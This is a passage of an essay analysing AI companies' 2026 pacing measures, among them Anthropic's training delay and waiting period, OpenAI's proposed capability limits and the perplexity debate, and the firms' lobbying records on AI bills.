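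### Fourteen days and six weeks

On 30 November Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. The company would also wait 14 days after training each model that advances the frontier before using it to improve its successors. The Straits Times noted that Amodei wanted the law to require 60 to 90 days. Anthropic had also held back the general release of new frontier models.

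Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, quotes Amodei as calling the six-week delay "very substantial" because American frontier companies are rarely more than a few months apart. But Anthropic's research continued during the delay, so the January model may benefit from ideas that a November model would have missed. The company also gained from moving staff to security work, where they found and fixed more than 18,000 problems in its internal systems. Some of these problems could presumably have helped thieves or spies.

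Investors did not seem alarmed. The shares rose about 8% in early trading that day, to $98.85, which was 19% above the offer price. Share prices move for many reasons, so this is only weak evidence that the delay cost the company little.

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, estimated how much the steps would slow dangerous AI. Lifland (2026) published the estimates the next day in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*. The figures are medians from a model with wide uncertainty.

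| Step | Delay to full automation of AI research | Delay to automation of nearly all office work |
|---|---|---|
| A wait of 60 to 90 days, as Amodei wants in law | About 2 months | About 3.5 to 5 months |
| A wait of 14 days, kept up throughout | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks |

The six-week training delay has a much smaller effect, pushing back dangerous capabilities by only two or three days in the model, though Lifland thinks this estimate is slightly too low. The wait has a larger effect because it keeps the newest AI out of the research.

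Olle Häggström, a Swedish mathematician, thought Anthropic's offer to slow down was absurdly small. In Häggström (2026), *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, he compares it to slowing a car from 90 to 85 kilometres an hour in thick fog near the Grand Canyon. He supposes that the most dangerous period will span six more generations of models, so waiting 14 days for each would add 84 days in total.

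Both critics are judging whether the steps are adequate, not whether they are sincere. Anthropic accepted some real delay that no law required, just after taking on shareholders who might object. A company seeking only regulatory capture would not have done that. The delay also shows roughly how much of its lead Anthropic will risk on its own, which is a matter of weeks, even though its chief executive says the stakes include losing control of AI.

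### OpenAI's proposed limits and Kaplan's reply

OpenAI published a proposal on the same day. Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI Calls for Shared Limits on Superintelligence to Keep Humans in Control*, quotes its statement that Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, "would rather never build superintelligence" than surrender humanity's control over its future. They want the leading companies to agree on how far AI may exceed human ability, and to prove their safeguards work before passing each limit. The limits could loosen as safety methods improve. But OpenAI also writes in *People must remain in control of the future* that it believes "it is imperative to continue building smarter AI".

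A company gives up nothing by promising to respect limits that nobody has agreed on yet. The proposal's value depends on what the companies measure and where they set the limit. Stanciuc (2026) reported a week earlier, in *OpenAI's chief scientist calls for industry-wide limits on AI models*, that the chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, had suggested measuring perplexity, which shows how well a model predicts text after pretraining.

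To calculate perplexity, researchers take the natural logarithm of the probability that the model gave to each word that actually came next, average the results and remove the minus sign. This gives the loss, and perplexity is *e* raised to the power of the loss. A model that always gave the right word a one-in-ten chance would have a loss of about 2.3 and a perplexity of 10. If it improved to one in five, its perplexity would fall to 5. A shared limit would forbid companies to go below a certain perplexity until they could understand and monitor their models well enough.

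Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). He praised Pachocki for publishing OpenAI's figures, which companies rarely do, and released Anthropic's in return. He offered to work on shared measures, but he said this one misses much of what makes a model capable, would be easy for companies to game, and would push them towards reinforcement learning, the later stage of training in which models learn to solve problems and write code.

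Bootleggers care about this kind of detail. A limit on perplexity would most restrict a company that depends on pretraining, while a company that gets more from reinforcement learning could carry on almost as before. Either company might therefore prefer the measure that suits its own methods. Kaplan's objection is sound whatever his motive, because perplexity leaves out the later stage. Both companies also gave up a little secrecy in the exchange, which makes it slightly better evidence of good faith than their earlier statements.

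### Whether one company can stop alone

All of these proposals leave the largest steps to others because, the companies say, stopping alone would make things worse. Anthropic says that if one developer paused, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace" (Shapero, 2026, *Anthropic narrows AI safety policy pledge*). Google DeepMind's chief executive has expressed a similar view. Amodei adds that authoritarian states might build powerful AI first, and calls a pause "infeasible and undesirable".

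An example with invented numbers shows when the argument works. Suppose a careful company has a 60% chance of being the first to build dangerous AI and, if it is first, a 5% chance of causing a catastrophe. Stopping makes its own AI safer but gives its only rival a better chance of building dangerous AI first.

| What the careful company does | Chance it is first | Catastrophe if it is first | Total risk if the rival's figure is 20% | Total risk if the rival's figure is 5% |
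|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carries on | 60% | 5% | 11% | 5% |
| Stops briefly | 55% | 3% | 10.7% | 3.9% |
| Stops for a long time | 30% | 2% | 14.6% | 4.1% |

The argument that stopping raises the total risk holds only if a company stops long enough to lose a lot of ground and its rivals are far more reckless. A brief stop slightly lowers the risk even with such rivals. Every company can believe that the others are more reckless. Coxon, in a post that paddo quotes, wrote that people at Anthropic "believe no one else will act responsibly".

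In 2026, OpenAI stopped training twice and Anthropic delayed a training run by six weeks, each without waiting for a rival to agree. This refutes the strongest form of the claim that a company can't slow down alone. Companies can evidently withstand a pause of weeks, but none has tried stopping for a year. If the leaders are only a few months apart, a company that stopped for that long would probably lose its place.

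Anthropic's history also weakens the claim that it is futile for one company to act alone. The company says that OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar safety frameworks within months of its 2023 policy. A framework is much easier to copy than a pause, but the example shows that rivals sometimes follow.

A company could also promise to stop if named rivals did the same and outside evaluators confirmed it. If any rival refused, the company would lose nothing and everyone would know which rival it was. Amodei warns that some kinds of coordination are "legally challenging", since competitors who agree to limit output can look like a cartel. Pachocki's plan may partly avoid this problem because each company would adopt the limits individually.

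Lifland accepts much of the companies' premise but draws a stronger conclusion. He thinks making superintelligence safe will take many years of slowdown, far longer than America's lead over China. He wants the US to pause AI research as soon as possible, then negotiate an international deal, and resume slowly only if China is determined to race. On this view, the difficulty of stopping alone is a reason for a government-led pause, and companies that cite that difficulty should be pressing for one.

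### What the companies asked of lawmakers

Executives risk little by calling for laws that are unlikely to pass. Condon reported that Donald Trump ruled out "putting on brakes" in the same week that OpenAI paused. The two companies' positions on actual bills are better evidence, and OpenAI has the weaker record.

| Proposal | What it would do | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 1047 (2024, vetoed) | Require safety plans for models that cost over $100 million to train, and make developers liable for some disasters | Opposed it | Asked for changes, then cautiously favoured it |
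| Federal limits on state AI laws (2025) | Stop states from enforcing their own rules | Asked for relief from state laws | Opposed a ten-year ban on state laws |
| California's SB 53 (2025, now law) | Make large developers publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents | Did not endorse it; denies opposing it | Endorsed it |

Altman asked the US Senate for a licensing system in May 2023. A month later Time revealed that OpenAI had lobbied the European Union for lighter rules on general-purpose models. OpenAI also opposed SB 1047, which spared small developers and applied to the richest, the opposite of a bill that protects large companies from smaller rivals. Brockman, who signed November's proposal for limits, is also a main donor to Leading the Future, which wants light regulation. OpenAI's leaders may still believe their warnings, but the company has resisted binding rules more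 often than it has sought them. That is ordinary lobbying against regulation, and it gives little support to the theory that OpenAI spreads fear in order to be regulated.

Anthropic's record is closer to what its leaders say, though SB 53 mostly required things the company already did. Its current position goes further than that law. Amodei wants mandatory testing by outsiders and government power to block dangerous training as well as releases. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, quotes him as saying that a federal law should be "a floor rather than a ceiling", and that complying with it should not protect companies from lawsuits. A firm seeking regulatory capture would badly want that protection, so Amodei's rejection of it is some of the better evidence against that charge.

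The three bills that Mowshowitz lists as Amodei's requests (Match, AI Overwatch and Chip Security) are less impressive. They concern controls on the chips and chip-making equipment that China needs, so they would hinder Anthropic's Chinese competitors and require little of Anthropic.

Fight for the Future thinks lawmakers should not take their rules from these executives. Its director, Evan Greer, called the idea that industry leaders are best placed to write AI policy "horseshit". She still wants Congress to act urgently, but to listen to independent experts and the communities most affected, and to avoid "undermining open source models or entrenching the largest players".

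Her last condition is a practical test of Amodei's principles. A company worth more than a trillion dollars can easily afford mandatory tests and resident evaluators, but a start-up may not. Whether such a law would entrench the leading companies depends mostly on which developers it covers. SB 1047's threshold of $100 million shows that lawmakers can write a safety law that exempts nearly all start-ups.
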